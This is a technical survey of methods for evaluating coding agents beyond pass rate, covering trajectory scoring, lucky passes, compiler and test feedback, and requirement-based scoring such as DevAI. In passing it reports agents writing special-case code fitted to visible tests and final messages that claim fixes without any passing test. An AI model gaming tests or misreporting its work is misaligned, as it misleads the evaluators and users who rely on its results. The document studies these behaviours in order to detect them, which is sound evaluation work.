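Evaluators can judge an agent's plan without a reference plan by giving it to another run and checking whether it helps. Hayashi, Pang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement*. Their agent attempted a task, condensed the attempt into a short plan that included its limitations, and tried the task again with the plan. With GPT-5, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by a relative 7.2%. Some of that gain may come from the agent having already seen the code. A fairer test would compare the second attempt with one that has the same budget and a plain summary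 of the first attempt instead of the plan.

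## Comparing how successful runs reached their result

Two coding agents solved the same repair task from pytest, a testing tool for Python. Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, took 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly had to recover from failed actions. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair to show that a pass rate leaves out such differences. TRAJEVAL's labels don't capture them either, because only failed runs receive a label.

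### Scoring a run against other successful runs

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely each successful run follows the routes that other successful runs took. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated system with the same name, which combines formal checks with reviews written by a language model.

Sahoo and colleagues' program first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (reasoning and bookkeeping), much like the phase letters in the previous section. It then merges five passing runs of a task into one branching reference. If two runs begin by reading overlapping parts of the same file, they share a starting point, and the reference branches where their actions start to differ. Each path through the reference is one known way to solve the task. The reference never includes the run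 under review.

The run's score is a weighted average of six parts, each from 0 to 100:

| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | How much of the best-matching path the run contains |
| Coherence | 25% | Whether the run moves forward without going back or blindly repeating itself |
| Stages completed | 18% | Share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once |
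| Stage order | 12% | How similar the order of the stages is |
| Action match | 10% | Whether the actions match the reference in order, with few extra ones |
| Outcome | 10% | 100 for a pass, 0 for a failure |

The formula for coherence, which is multiplied by 100 before it enters the average, is

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Suppose an agent reads two files, makes an edit, blindly repeats it, runs a test, goes back to reading, edits again and runs the test again. Four of its seven moves go to a later stage, one goes back to an earlier stage and two stay in the same stage. Coherence is 4/5 × 6/7 = 0.69, where the second factor accounts for the one blind retry. If the run also scores 20 for coverage, 75 for stages completed, 60 for stage order and 25 for action match, its total is about 55.

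Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run ideal if it scores at least 70, solid from 47 up to 70, and lucky below 47. The run above would count as solid, although it has little in common with the reference.

They applied the method to eight models running in OpenHands on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 20.2% were ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% lucky. Fixed rules divided the 122 lucky passes into five kinds:

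| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Typical course | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps and no test | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts until one works | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests accept | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused searching | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sound approach missing from the reference | 233,000 |

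Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by them.

Ranking the models by the average score of their passing runs gives a different order from ranking them by pass rate:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
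| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

The kinds of lucky pass also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 unverified ones, and GPT-4.1 produced all five with excessive exploration. In one of those five, GPT-4.1 fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, ran the tests successfully at step 43, and then kept exploring for another 57 steps.

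### How much luck was involved

A lucky pass is roughly a passing run that resembles a failed one. The score doesn't measure how easily the agent could have failed, although the word "lucky" implies that it does. The cut-off of 47 comes from a second score with similar components. Sahoo and colleagues chose that score's weights to separate passing from failing runs in a pilot of 278 runs, and found that a threshold of 46.4 worked best. They rounded it up and applied it to the score in the table above, which has different weights.

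By the paper's own account, 15 of the 122 lucky runs (12.3%) don't belong in the group. They were divergent but valid, and scored low mainly because the reference contained no similar solution. Without them, the lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%. The share also depends on which runs are used as references. It was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from other passing runs, leaving out those by the model under review.

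The "incomplete" label is also doubtful, because it is based on low overlap with the reference rather than on extra tests of the patch. The paper's example is a six-step run by GPT-5.3-Codex on a task from the Requests library. The agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug and never edited the library, yet the run counts as a pass. A fail-to-pass test shouldn't pass on unchanged code, so either the record is missing an edit or the test result is wrong. The same task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

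Lucky runs were not generally more wasteful than ideal ones. The program found repeated cycles of actions in 41.5% of ideal runs and 15.6% of lucky ones, and redundant steps in 57.2% of ideal runs and 24.6% of lucky ones. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to length, since ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but each one wasted 11.4 steps in lucky runs and 2.7 in ideal ones. The coherence formula has a related weakness, because it lowers the score when an agent goes back to reading code after a test, even if the test failed and going back was sensible.

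Merging the runs doesn't help the score separate passes from failures. A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.766 with the merged reference and 0.805 when Sahoo and colleagues compared each run with individual passing runs and kept the best match. They still prefer the merged reference because it shows where a run left the known routes, which is a fair reason to use it for diagnosis.

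GPT-4o probably didn't rise from eighth to third place just because it solved easier tasks, where orderly work is easier. When Sahoo and colleagues compared the models on only the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once, the order stayed the same. GPT-4o also stayed third when they included its failed runs and removed the points for passing.

The order at the top is less certain. When the references were rebuilt from any model's passing runs, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.5, 67.4 and 67.0, and Sonnet fell from first place to third. The gap between these three and GPT-4.1, which scored 54.5, is much more certain.

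The labels help evaluators choose which passing runs to review by hand. Claude Opus 4.6's unverified passes, for example, are worth reviewing because a fix written in three or four steps without testing may have been memorised. To find out whether lucky passes are riskier, an evaluator could run strengthened tests, such as those from *SWE-ABS*, on the patches in all three groups and compare how many fail.

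### Finding patterns and aligning two runs

TRACEPROBE, a system that Shu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, reports named patterns instead of a total score. It sorts every action into one of nine types: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigating, fetching and reasoning. It also records each action's outcome, such as whether an edit failed, remained to the end or was removed by a later change. It then applies fixed rules to detect patterns such as search loops.

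The team ran five combinations of scaffold and model on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which gave 2,500 trajectories. They then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-bench Pro. The last two columns below show the odds of each pattern in resolved runs divided by its odds in failed runs. A value below 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

| Pattern | Rule | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
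| Search loop | Ten or more searches or reads in a row with no edit or test | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Repeated reading | Same file read three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Failed edit cycles | Two or more read–edit–read cycles on a file in which the edit fails or disappears | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Repeated search | Same search twice within ten actions | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Unsupported claim | Final message reports a fix, but no test passed after the last edit | 0.78 | 1.11 |
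| No test near the end | No recognised test after the last edit and within the final five actions | 1.23 | 0.85 |

Only the search loop was clearly linked to failure on both benchmarks. The link between repeated reading and failure was weaker on SWE-bench Pro, and the other four patterns in the table were linked to failure on one benchmark and success on the other. For example, failed edit cycles were a warning sign on one benchmark but slightly more common in successful runs on the other.

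Even the search loop is weak evidence that a particular run failed, because it occurred in 41.1% of resolved runs and 56.1% of failed ones. It also occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so part of its link with failure probably reflects task difficulty.

The signals about testing look less reliable than those about searching. TRACEPROBE detected a test or similar check near the end of about 38% of the Verified runs, but in each of the five settings it recorded a passing check anywhere in the run for fewer than 5% of tasks, so it probably misses most passing tests.

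TRACEPROBE can also align two runs of the same task. It finds the longest series of matching actions that appear in the same order in both, and treats all other actions as differences. Suppose one agent reads file A, edits it and runs a test, while another reads file B, reads A, edits A twice and runs the test. The shared series is reading A, editing A and running the test. The differences are reading file B and the extra edit. Further rules classify such differences by whether they concern the choice of files, the stability of edits or behaviour near the end of the run.

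Some of these differences were only weakly related to failure. When GPT-5.4 failed a task in one of two scaffolds, Codex or OpenCode, and solved it in the other, the choice of files differed in 95.0% of comparisons. But it also differed in 93.0% of all comparisons between the two scaffolds, regardless of outcome. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, so differences in the choice of files were more strongly associated with failure.

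The result can also depend on which successful run serves as the reference. When Shu and colleagues switched to the shortest successful run for each task, the verdict changed in only 0.69% of comparisons for files but in 22.1% for edit stability.

In OpenCode, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved nearly the same share of tasks (71.6% and 71.4%). But GLM-5 took a median of 33 steps per task, compared with 17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its actions were about twice as likely to fail.

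### Different habits behind equal pass rates

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, looked for such contrasts on a much larger scale. They analysed 143,209 trajectories from 117 models and found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had pass rates within one percentage point. They compared each pair on six measures: number of actions, share of actions spent exploring, edits to program files, test runs, immediate repeats of a failed action, and actions after the last useful one.

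In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three measures. To rule out chance, Badertdinov and Golubev split each agent's runs into two halves and compared the halves. Only 0.78% of those comparisons showed differences on at least three measures.

Agents with equal pass rates may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the differences in how they worked. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore describe three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts. On one, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. These are selected examples, so they show that large differences are possible but not how common they are on such tasks.

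The number of actions is a poor measure of waste. On another of the three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol read up to 800 lines of a file with one command, while Claude Opus 5 explored in many small steps. Extra actions can also be useful work. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to very high, its average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, mostly because it explored and read more. It also reviewed its changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs, up from 12.7%. The number of actions after the last useful one did not clearly change.

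### Whether the method matters if the code is right

The record of a run might help to find defects that tests and reviewers miss, so it may matter even to someone who only wants a working patch. Ignoring how the agent arrived at the patch seems reasonable if the patch is known to be right and the run is already paid for.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested this on 339 patches that three coding agents had written for DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark. The reviewers were AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. A model compared each patch with the reference patch and listed the defects, producing 882 comments in total. The team measured what share of these comments the reviewers also made.

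Reviewers who saw only the patch and the project found 23.03% of the defects on average. With the full trajectory, they found 25.87%, but results improved in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory's text, so Luo and colleagues tried other ways of presenting it. The most successful was a map in which the reviewer turned events from the run into specific questions about the code and then checked them.

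| What the reviewer had, besides the patch and project | All defects found | Defects that explain a failed task | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The user's request and the agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 |
| A map of questions based on the trajectory | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 |

In one case, the agent was extending cattrs, a library that converts dictionaries into typed Python objects. During the run, the agent wrote that its new code would still use any conversion functions that developers had registered. The reviewer checked this by registering a function that always returned 999. The new code ignored it and returned 1. The defect was visible in the patch, but the reviewer knew where to look because of the agent's message.

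Only the reviewers who saw the trajectory were also given the task description, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the user had asked for. A fair control would have given the other reviewers the description along with the patch. The 40.40% figure is also based on only 51 defects.

Luo and colleagues did not check whether the reviewers' other comments were correct. However, reviewers with the map wrote only slightly more comments in total than those without a trajectory (1,994 compared with 1,945), so the additional defects they found were not just a result of commenting more. Trajectories probably help AI reviewers, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment did not test human reviewers.

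Token use is a more direct reason to care about method. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to repeated file views, retry loops and work after a passing solution. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured work after a passing solution in five models. In its main settings, a median of 35 to 60% of a solved run's steps came after the first correct patch. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix with a later edit.

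Not all these steps are waste, because the agent has no confirmation that its patch is correct. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), stopping SWE-agent the first time its own tests passed saved 59.9% of the cost but lowered the pass rate by 5.4 points. When runs continued past that point, 24 incorrect patches became correct and only 3 correct ones broke. Waiting until the same patch had passed four times saved about a third of the cost and lowered the pass rate by at most 0.6 points.

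Evaluators can measure this for their own agents by saving the patch after every edit and running the hidden tests on each saved version after the run ends. The results show when the agent first had a correct patch, how much it spent afterwards and whether it kept the fix. When comparing two agents, it is best to use tasks that both have solved, with several runs of each, and to compare money spent rather than steps. Low-cost passes still need checking, because the cheapest lucky passes in Sahoo and colleagues' data were those in which the agent ran no tests.

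## Measuring how an agent uses compiler errors and test output

An agent that runs its code gets a report from a compiler, an interpreter or a test runner. A compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs and lists where the code breaks the language's rules, for example by using an undefined name or passing text where a function expects a number. An interpreter, which Python uses, executes the program directly and stops at the first faulty line it reaches, so it misses mistakes in lines that never run. A test runner lists the tests that failed, usually with the expected and actual results. Its report shows that the program is wrong for a particular input, but often not which line is wrong.

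The same mistake can produce different errors in different languages. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on contest problems in five languages and examined samples of the failures. A missing import stops a C++ program from compiling, but a Python program fails only when it reaches the line that needs the import. If an integer grows too large for its type, a Rust program in debug mode stops with an error, while a C or Java program typically continues with a wrong value and fails a test. Different kinds of error across languages therefore don't always mean that the models made different mistakes.

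A passing run gets the same score whether the agent understood the compiler errors and test output or kept guessing until the errors went away. The difference matters because guessing uses more compute and will probably fail more often on errors with less obvious fixes.

### Splitting the pass rate

Five measures cover most of what an evaluator needs:

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| First-attempt compile rate | Programs that compile at once / all programs |
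| One-message repair rate | Programs that compile after one error report / programs that did not compile at first |
| New-error rate | Repairs that introduce a new error / all repairs |
| Rounds needed | Median number of reports before the code compiles or passes, plus the share of programs that never do |
| Correctness once compiled | Programs that pass the tests / programs that compile |

Suppose an agent writes programs for 200 tasks. Of these, 140 compile at once, and 45 of the other 60 compile after one error message. In the end, 120 pass the tests. The first-attempt compile rate is 70%, the repair rate is 45/60 = 75%, and correctness once compiled is 120/185 = 65%. Together they give the pass rate:

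pass rate = (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75) × 0.65 = 0.60

The split shows where improvement would help most. If the agent also got the last 15 programs to compile, and they were correct as often as the others, about 10 more would pass. Raising the share of compiled programs that are correct from 65% to 75% would add about 19 passes.

Even the estimate of 10 may be too high, because programs that are hard to compile often belong to harder tasks. If 100 of the 140 programs that compiled on the first try passed, but only 20 of the 45 repaired ones did, the last 15 would probably add about 7 passes. Correctness is worth reporting separately for the two groups.

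New errors are the hardest of these to count. One mistake can produce many messages, and a compiler may not report a second mistake until the agent has fixed the first. A longer list of errors after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair did harm. It is safer to count a new error only if it is in code the repair changed, or if a test that used to pass now fails.

Evaluators also need to report the pass rate alongside the compile rate, because an agent can raise the compile rate without solving anything. For example, a Rust function whose body contains only a placeholder for unwritten code compiles without errors.

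### What a compiler message can fix

Nogueira and colleagues used 1,651 problems and collected five solutions per problem from each model. They then repeated the experiment with feedback, which gave the model up to two chances to revise a failed program. Feedback raised pass@1 by five percentage points on average. The table shows how the average share of test runs with each outcome changed, in percentage points:

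| Outcome | C | C++ | Java | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | +6 | +6 | +4 | +4 | +7 |
| Wrong output | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Ran out of time | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Error while running | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Did not compile | −4 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −8 |

In C, C++ and Rust, most of the improvement came from fixing compile errors, typically ones such as missing imports, undeclared variables and simple type mismatches, where the compiler reports the problem and its location. Rust had the most room for improvement, since compile errors accounted for about 23% of outcomes across the six models before feedback. Up to two rounds of feedback removed about a third of these errors. Some of the repaired Rust programs then gave wrong answers, which raised the wrong-answer row by three points.

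Programs with wrong logic hardly improved. In one problem, two players take turns choosing dishes, and each dish is worth a different amount to each player. A player should take the dish with the highest combined value, because taking it also denies it to the opponent. The model's program instead sorted the dishes by the difference between the two values. This code is valid, so a compiler reports no errors.

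However, the experiment gave the models little information about wrong answers. The prompt included the compiler's message after a compile error. After a wrong answer, it included only a notice that the program had compiled and failed the tests, and a reminder to print nothing except the answer. It left out the failing input and the expected output. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't repair logic errors when they have a useful test report.

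The five points may also come partly from the extra attempts. Without feedback, making five independent attempts instead of one raised the share of problems solved at least once by up to about 10 to 12 points. Two fresh attempts after each failure, with no message, might have gained as much as two rounds of feedback. But fresh attempts would probably have reduced wrong answers as well as compile errors, so the pattern in the table suggests that the compiler's messages did help. A control group told only "wrong, try again" would have shown how much of the gain came from the messages.

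### Feedback while the model is still writing

Compiler feedback made a much bigger difference in *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven newer models on Rust tasks chosen because they often lead to compile errors. In one set of tasks, the models translated C libraries into Rust. In the other, they wrote small programs using libraries whose functions had recently changed, so what they had learned in training was often out of date.

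The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, models got no feedback. In the second, the compiler checked each finished answer and the model could revise it, for up to 15 or 20 rounds depending on the task set. The third added checks while the model was still writing. A program completed the unfinished code with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler could read it. If the code already contained an error that no continuation could repair, the program stopped the model, showed it the error message and had it start again.

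On average, 65.9% of answers failed to compile without feedback, 20.7% with feedback on finished answers, and 13.1% with the earlier checks as well. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the translation tasks show how this affected the pass rate:

| Feedback | Compiles | Passes the tests | Passes, if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 32.0% | 66% |
| On finished answers | 92.5% | 61.0% | 66% |
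| Also during writing | 97.4% | 62.3% | 64% |

The pass rate almost doubled, but correctness once compiled, calculated from the first two columns, did not rise. Feedback helped by getting more programs to compile. The repaired programs may have belonged to harder tasks, so the model's logic could have improved slightly without raising the figure in the last column. Judging by the pass rates alone, Claude would seem to have become much better at translating C, but its main improvement was in following Rust's rules.

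The gain is larger than in *PROBE* at least partly because the tasks initially produced far more compile errors and the models had many more rounds to fix them. An agent that already writes code that compiles has little to gain from compiler feedback, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much that feedback helps.

Earlier feedback also produced shorter error reports. The compiler's reports on finished answers averaged 13.8 messages and sometimes contained several hundred, while reports during writing averaged 5.5. In a separate replay of faulty files, the system detected the first error a median of 3 lines after the line the compiler would later report, compared with 89 lines when the check ran only at the end of the file.

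Rounds are hard to compare because a restart after a few lines takes much less work than rewriting a complete file, but both count as one round. Compared with no feedback, feedback during writing added an average of 135 seconds per task, even though it interrupted the models. Giving feedback only on finished answers added an average of 233 seconds. Time or cost is therefore a useful addition to the number of rounds.

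The number of restarts gives some indication of how well a model uses error messages. Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model, needed more than ten restarts on 40.9% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues note that weaker models often repeated the same faulty opening. An evaluator can detect this automatically by checking whether the next attempt repeats the line named in the error message.

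### What test output adds

Unlike *PROBE*, *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) showed its models which test had failed. It tested nine combinations of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. Every combination included compiler messages. The combinations differed in how many of the tests the models saw results from (none, some or all) and in the written comments they received (none, a simulated novice's or a simulated expert's). GPT-4o wrote the comments. The novice mostly restated the other feedback, while the expert could see a correct solution.

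The models had up to ten turns to revise their code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4, followed by that of a much smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B:

| Test results shown | No comments | Novice comments | Expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 / 35.2 | 46.0 / 35.2 | 89.7 / 82.8 |
| Some tests | 60.3 / 37.7 | 61.9 / 43.3 | 91.1 / 82.5 |
| All tests | 70.5 / 37.5 | 72.5 / 48.2 | 92.5 / 83.1 |

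With compiler messages alone, both models scored the same as with no feedback. In Python, this kind of check finds little more than syntax errors, which the models rarely made. Test results raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points when it was given all of them. This is better evidence than *PROBE* offers on whether feedback can help models fix logical errors, and it suggests that a capable model can fix some of them when it is shown how its answers differ from the expected ones.

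DeepSeek-Coder gained only about two points from the same test results, and almost 11 more when GPT-4o restated them in plain language. The smaller model apparently had trouble interpreting the raw report, although GPT-4o may also have added its own explanation of the cause. Comparing an agent's scores with raw and restated messages helps show whether it can interpret them, because the number of attempts allowed stays the same.

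A high score in the expert column, by contrast, mainly shows that a model can carry out a correction someone else has worked out, because the expert had seen the solution. An agent working alone doesn't get such corrections.

Han and colleagues use two measures for repeated attempts. Recall is the share of problems solved within the attempt limit. Mean reciprocal rank also gives higher scores to problems solved in fewer attempts. It is the average score across all problems, where a problem scores 1 if the first attempt is correct, 1/2 if the second is, and so on, or 0 if none is. If an agent solves one problem on its first attempt, another on its fourth and a third never, its recall is 2/3 and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.42.

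The two measures can rank models differently. With all test results and no comments, GPT-4o had the higher mean reciprocal rank (57.9 against 56.1, on a scale of 0 to 100), but GPT-4 solved more problems (70.5% against 67.6%). Both measures include problems solved without feedback. To isolate repair, one can divide the number of problems solved only after feedback by the number that failed at first. That gives (70.5 − 46.0)/54.0 = 45% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-4o. By these figures GPT-4o was worse at repair, although it solved more problems on the first attempt and so may have been left with harder ones.

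The type of feedback can also change which model does better. ReflectionCoder 6.7B is a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained to revise code using all test results and novice comments. It solved slightly more problems than the original with that combination (50.4% against 48.2%), but fewer with expert comments alone (79.1% against 82.8%). Agents are therefore best tested with the kinds of feedback they will get in use.

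### When the agent sees the grading tests

If the evaluator also scores with the tests shown to the model in the "all tests" row, the model can write code that returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. The additional 10 points that GPT-4 gained from seeing all the tests instead of some may reflect better information, code fitted to the tests, or both.

Scores can rise very high when an agent sees the results of the benchmark's own tests. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a side experiment with Aider, an open-source coding agent, and OpenAI's o3. Without test feedback, 67.2% of the agent's programs were correct and secure. This rose to 94.7% after the agent saw the test results and retried once, and to 98.9% after up to three retries. The experiment had no separate tests, so it's unknown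 how many of the newly passing programs would also work on other inputs.

The study's main results come from 2,376 tasks in which a user makes three successive requests, which may add a feature, change a requirement or ask for tidier code. Models produced correct and secure code 20 to 27% less often than when they received the whole task at once. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. When Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated ones, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58%, close to its 56.8% on single requests. It scored 38.7% when each request built on the last. These tasks measure how well a model keeps track of changing instructions, so a low score doesn't show that the model is bad at using error messages.

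The simplest protection is to use one set of tests for feedback and another for grading. Chiarotto, Li and colleagues did this with HumanEval in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026). They told each model to turn the examples in the task description into tests, ran those tests, and returned any errors for one revision. The models saw a case from the benchmark's hidden tests only if the description already contained it.

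Most models improved by three to four points on the hidden tests. For the Qwen models, the gain was similar whether the count included the hidden tests or only the visible ones, but for CodeLlama and CodeGemma the two gains differed considerably. Chiarotto and colleagues noticed what looked like special-case code for particular visible tests. They also tried having one model write the code and another repair it, and found no significant difference between one repair round and three. They classified the remaining errors in four set-ups, and wrong logic was the most common cause in three of them.

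An evaluator can measure this kind of fitting by comparing repaired programs with those that passed the visible tests on the first attempt. Suppose 90 repaired programs pass the visible tests and 18 of them (20%) fail the hidden ones. Visible tests always miss some mistakes, so that rate alone is weak evidence of fitting. If only 8% of the first-attempt programs fail the hidden tests, the difference is a warning sign. The repaired programs may come from harder tasks, so the evaluator should also read a sample of them and look for code that returns a fixed answer for one particular input.

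### From single functions to repositories

Most of this evidence comes from short, self-contained programs. The general pattern probably holds in repositories too, since a compiler applies the same rules to a large project and still doesn't check whether the code does what the user wanted. The gains will probably differ in size, because an error message in a repository may point to one file when the cause is in another, and the agent has to decide when to run a check and which one to run.

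The tasks in *Generative Compilation* avoid much of this difficulty, although the paper calls them repository-level. In the translation tasks, the model wrote one file at a time, and the evaluators placed it among correct versions of the others. The other tasks were single-file programs. A fixed procedure ran the compiler, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would think to run it. The compile rate is also less informative on SWE-bench, whose projects are in Python. The nearest equivalents there are the share of edits that a syntax checker accepts and the share of failed commands that the agent later gets to work.

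Setting up a repository is a separate skill that SWE-bench's resolve rate doesn't cover, because the evaluator supplies a working environment. It can be scored step by step. Suppose an agent has to prepare 50 unfamiliar projects:

| Step completed | Projects | Share of those that reached the step |
|---|---|---|
| Required packages install | 45 | 90% |
| Project builds | 36 | 80% |
| Tests start | 30 | 83% |
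| Tests give the expected results on the unchanged code | 24 | 80% |

The overall success rate is 48%, and more projects fail at the build step than at any other. The last step requires a list of expected results from an environment that a person has checked. Without that list, an agent could get a project to build by removing the component that caused the error. The repair measures also apply within each step. For example, one can measure the share of failed installations that the agent fixes after one message.

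For repair tasks, the trajectory contains most of the data needed to measure how an agent uses errors. Each failed command starts an episode, which ends when the same check succeeds or the agent gives up. The evaluator records how many attempts the episode took, whether the next edit addressed the reported problem, and whether that edit caused a new error. A test written to reproduce the bug is expected to fail at first, so its failure should not count as an error to repair until the agent has attempted a fix.

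To test whether an agent uses an error message or guesses at the fix, the evaluator can restart it several times from the point just after the error. In half of the restarts the agent sees the full message, and in the other half it sees only that the command failed. If the agent repairs 70% of errors with the message and 65% without it, the text of the message contributed little, however high the final pass rate is. In the restarts without the message, the evaluator also has to hide the text when the agent reruns the command.

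## Breaking a task into requirements and scoring each one

An agent that builds a whole program can get some parts right and others wrong, and a single pass or fail doesn't show which. To measure how much of the requested software the agent built, an evaluator can divide the request into requirements and give partial credit when the agent meets only some of them. Each requirement is one thing the finished software must do or contain, and can be checked separately.

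The DevAI benchmark uses this approach. Zhuge and colleagues proposed it because of gaps they saw in HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench. Each of its 55 tasks describes a small AI application, such as a program that sorts tweets by mood. The tasks have 365 requirements in total (about 6.6 per task) and 125 optional preferences. The agent receives an ordinary written request, and evaluators check its output against each requirement.

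### From a request to a dependency graph

In task 51, the user wants images with hidden text, made by following a blog post. The benchmark splits the request into three requirements:

| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| R0: a script that follows the blog post is in src/visualize.py | Nothing |
| R1: the images have 1080p resolution and are in the folder results/ | R0 |
| R2: images with the hidden word "FUTURE" are in results/ | R1 |

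The links between requirements form a dependency graph, in which each requirement points to its prerequisites and no chain of links leads back to where it started. An evaluator can then compute three results:

independent score = requirements met / all requirements

dependent score = requirements met whose prerequisites, direct and indirect, are also met / all requirements

task solved = 1 if the agent meets every requirement, otherwise 0

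Suppose the agent writes a working script but saves it under another name, so only R0 fails and the task is unsolved. The independent score is 2/3. The dependent score is 0, because R1 depends on R0 directly and R2 depends on R0 through R1.

*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the dependent score that checks only direct prerequisites, not indirect ones. This agent would score 1/3 under that formula, because R2 depends directly only on R1, which the agent met. To avoid this, an evaluator can work through the graph from the start and credit a requirement only if all its prerequisites have already earned credit.

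Dependencies can also be too strict. Another DevAI task has five requirements: load a set of tweets, clean the text, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier, and save its accuracy. The last three depend on the cleaning step. An agent that does everything except remove the punctuation has an independent score of 4/5 but a dependent score of only 1/5, although its classifier would run and might work almost as well. A dependency is easiest to defend when the later part can't work or be checked without the earlier one.

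### Writing requirements that someone can check

The requirements for Task 51 also contain two common mistakes. R1 combines two conditions, the resolution and the folder, so an agent that saves images at the right resolution in the wrong folder gets no credit for the resolution. Splitting combined requirements fixes this. The user asked the agent to check by hand that the images contain the text, but none of the three requirements covers this. Comparing the list with the request sentence by sentence should catch such omissions.

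*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents on reproducing the results of 20 AI research papers. The team kept splitting each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes. They worked with one original author per paper, spent several weeks on each paper, and ended up with 8,316 separate requirements.

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 1,446 requirements, in which agents use an existing application and then rebuild it. One annotator tried out each of the 54 applications and took screenshots, and a language model drafted the requirements from them. A second annotator checked the draft against the real application and removed anything ambiguous or untestable. Each requirement lists the steps to perform and the expected result, so a replica with a different layout can still pass. For the websites,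 the team also listed features outside the scope of the test, such as payments and live data, so agents don't lose points for leaving them out.

Before using a list of requirements, an evaluator can test it on a reference solution and on an empty project. Rontogiannis and colleagues wrote reference solutions for DevAI that met 92.6% of the requirements on average. Some tasks needed datasets that were no longer available, and the judge model rejected some correct work. An agent scored in the same way could therefore fall short of 100% for reasons unrelated to its ability. Testing an empty project shows which requirements give credit for no work.

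### What the DevAI scores show

Zhuge and colleagues tested three open-source systems, all running GPT-4o with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Three experts checked the results and discussed each requirement until they agreed:

| System | Independent score | Dependent score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% | 1 of 55 |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% | 1 of 55 |

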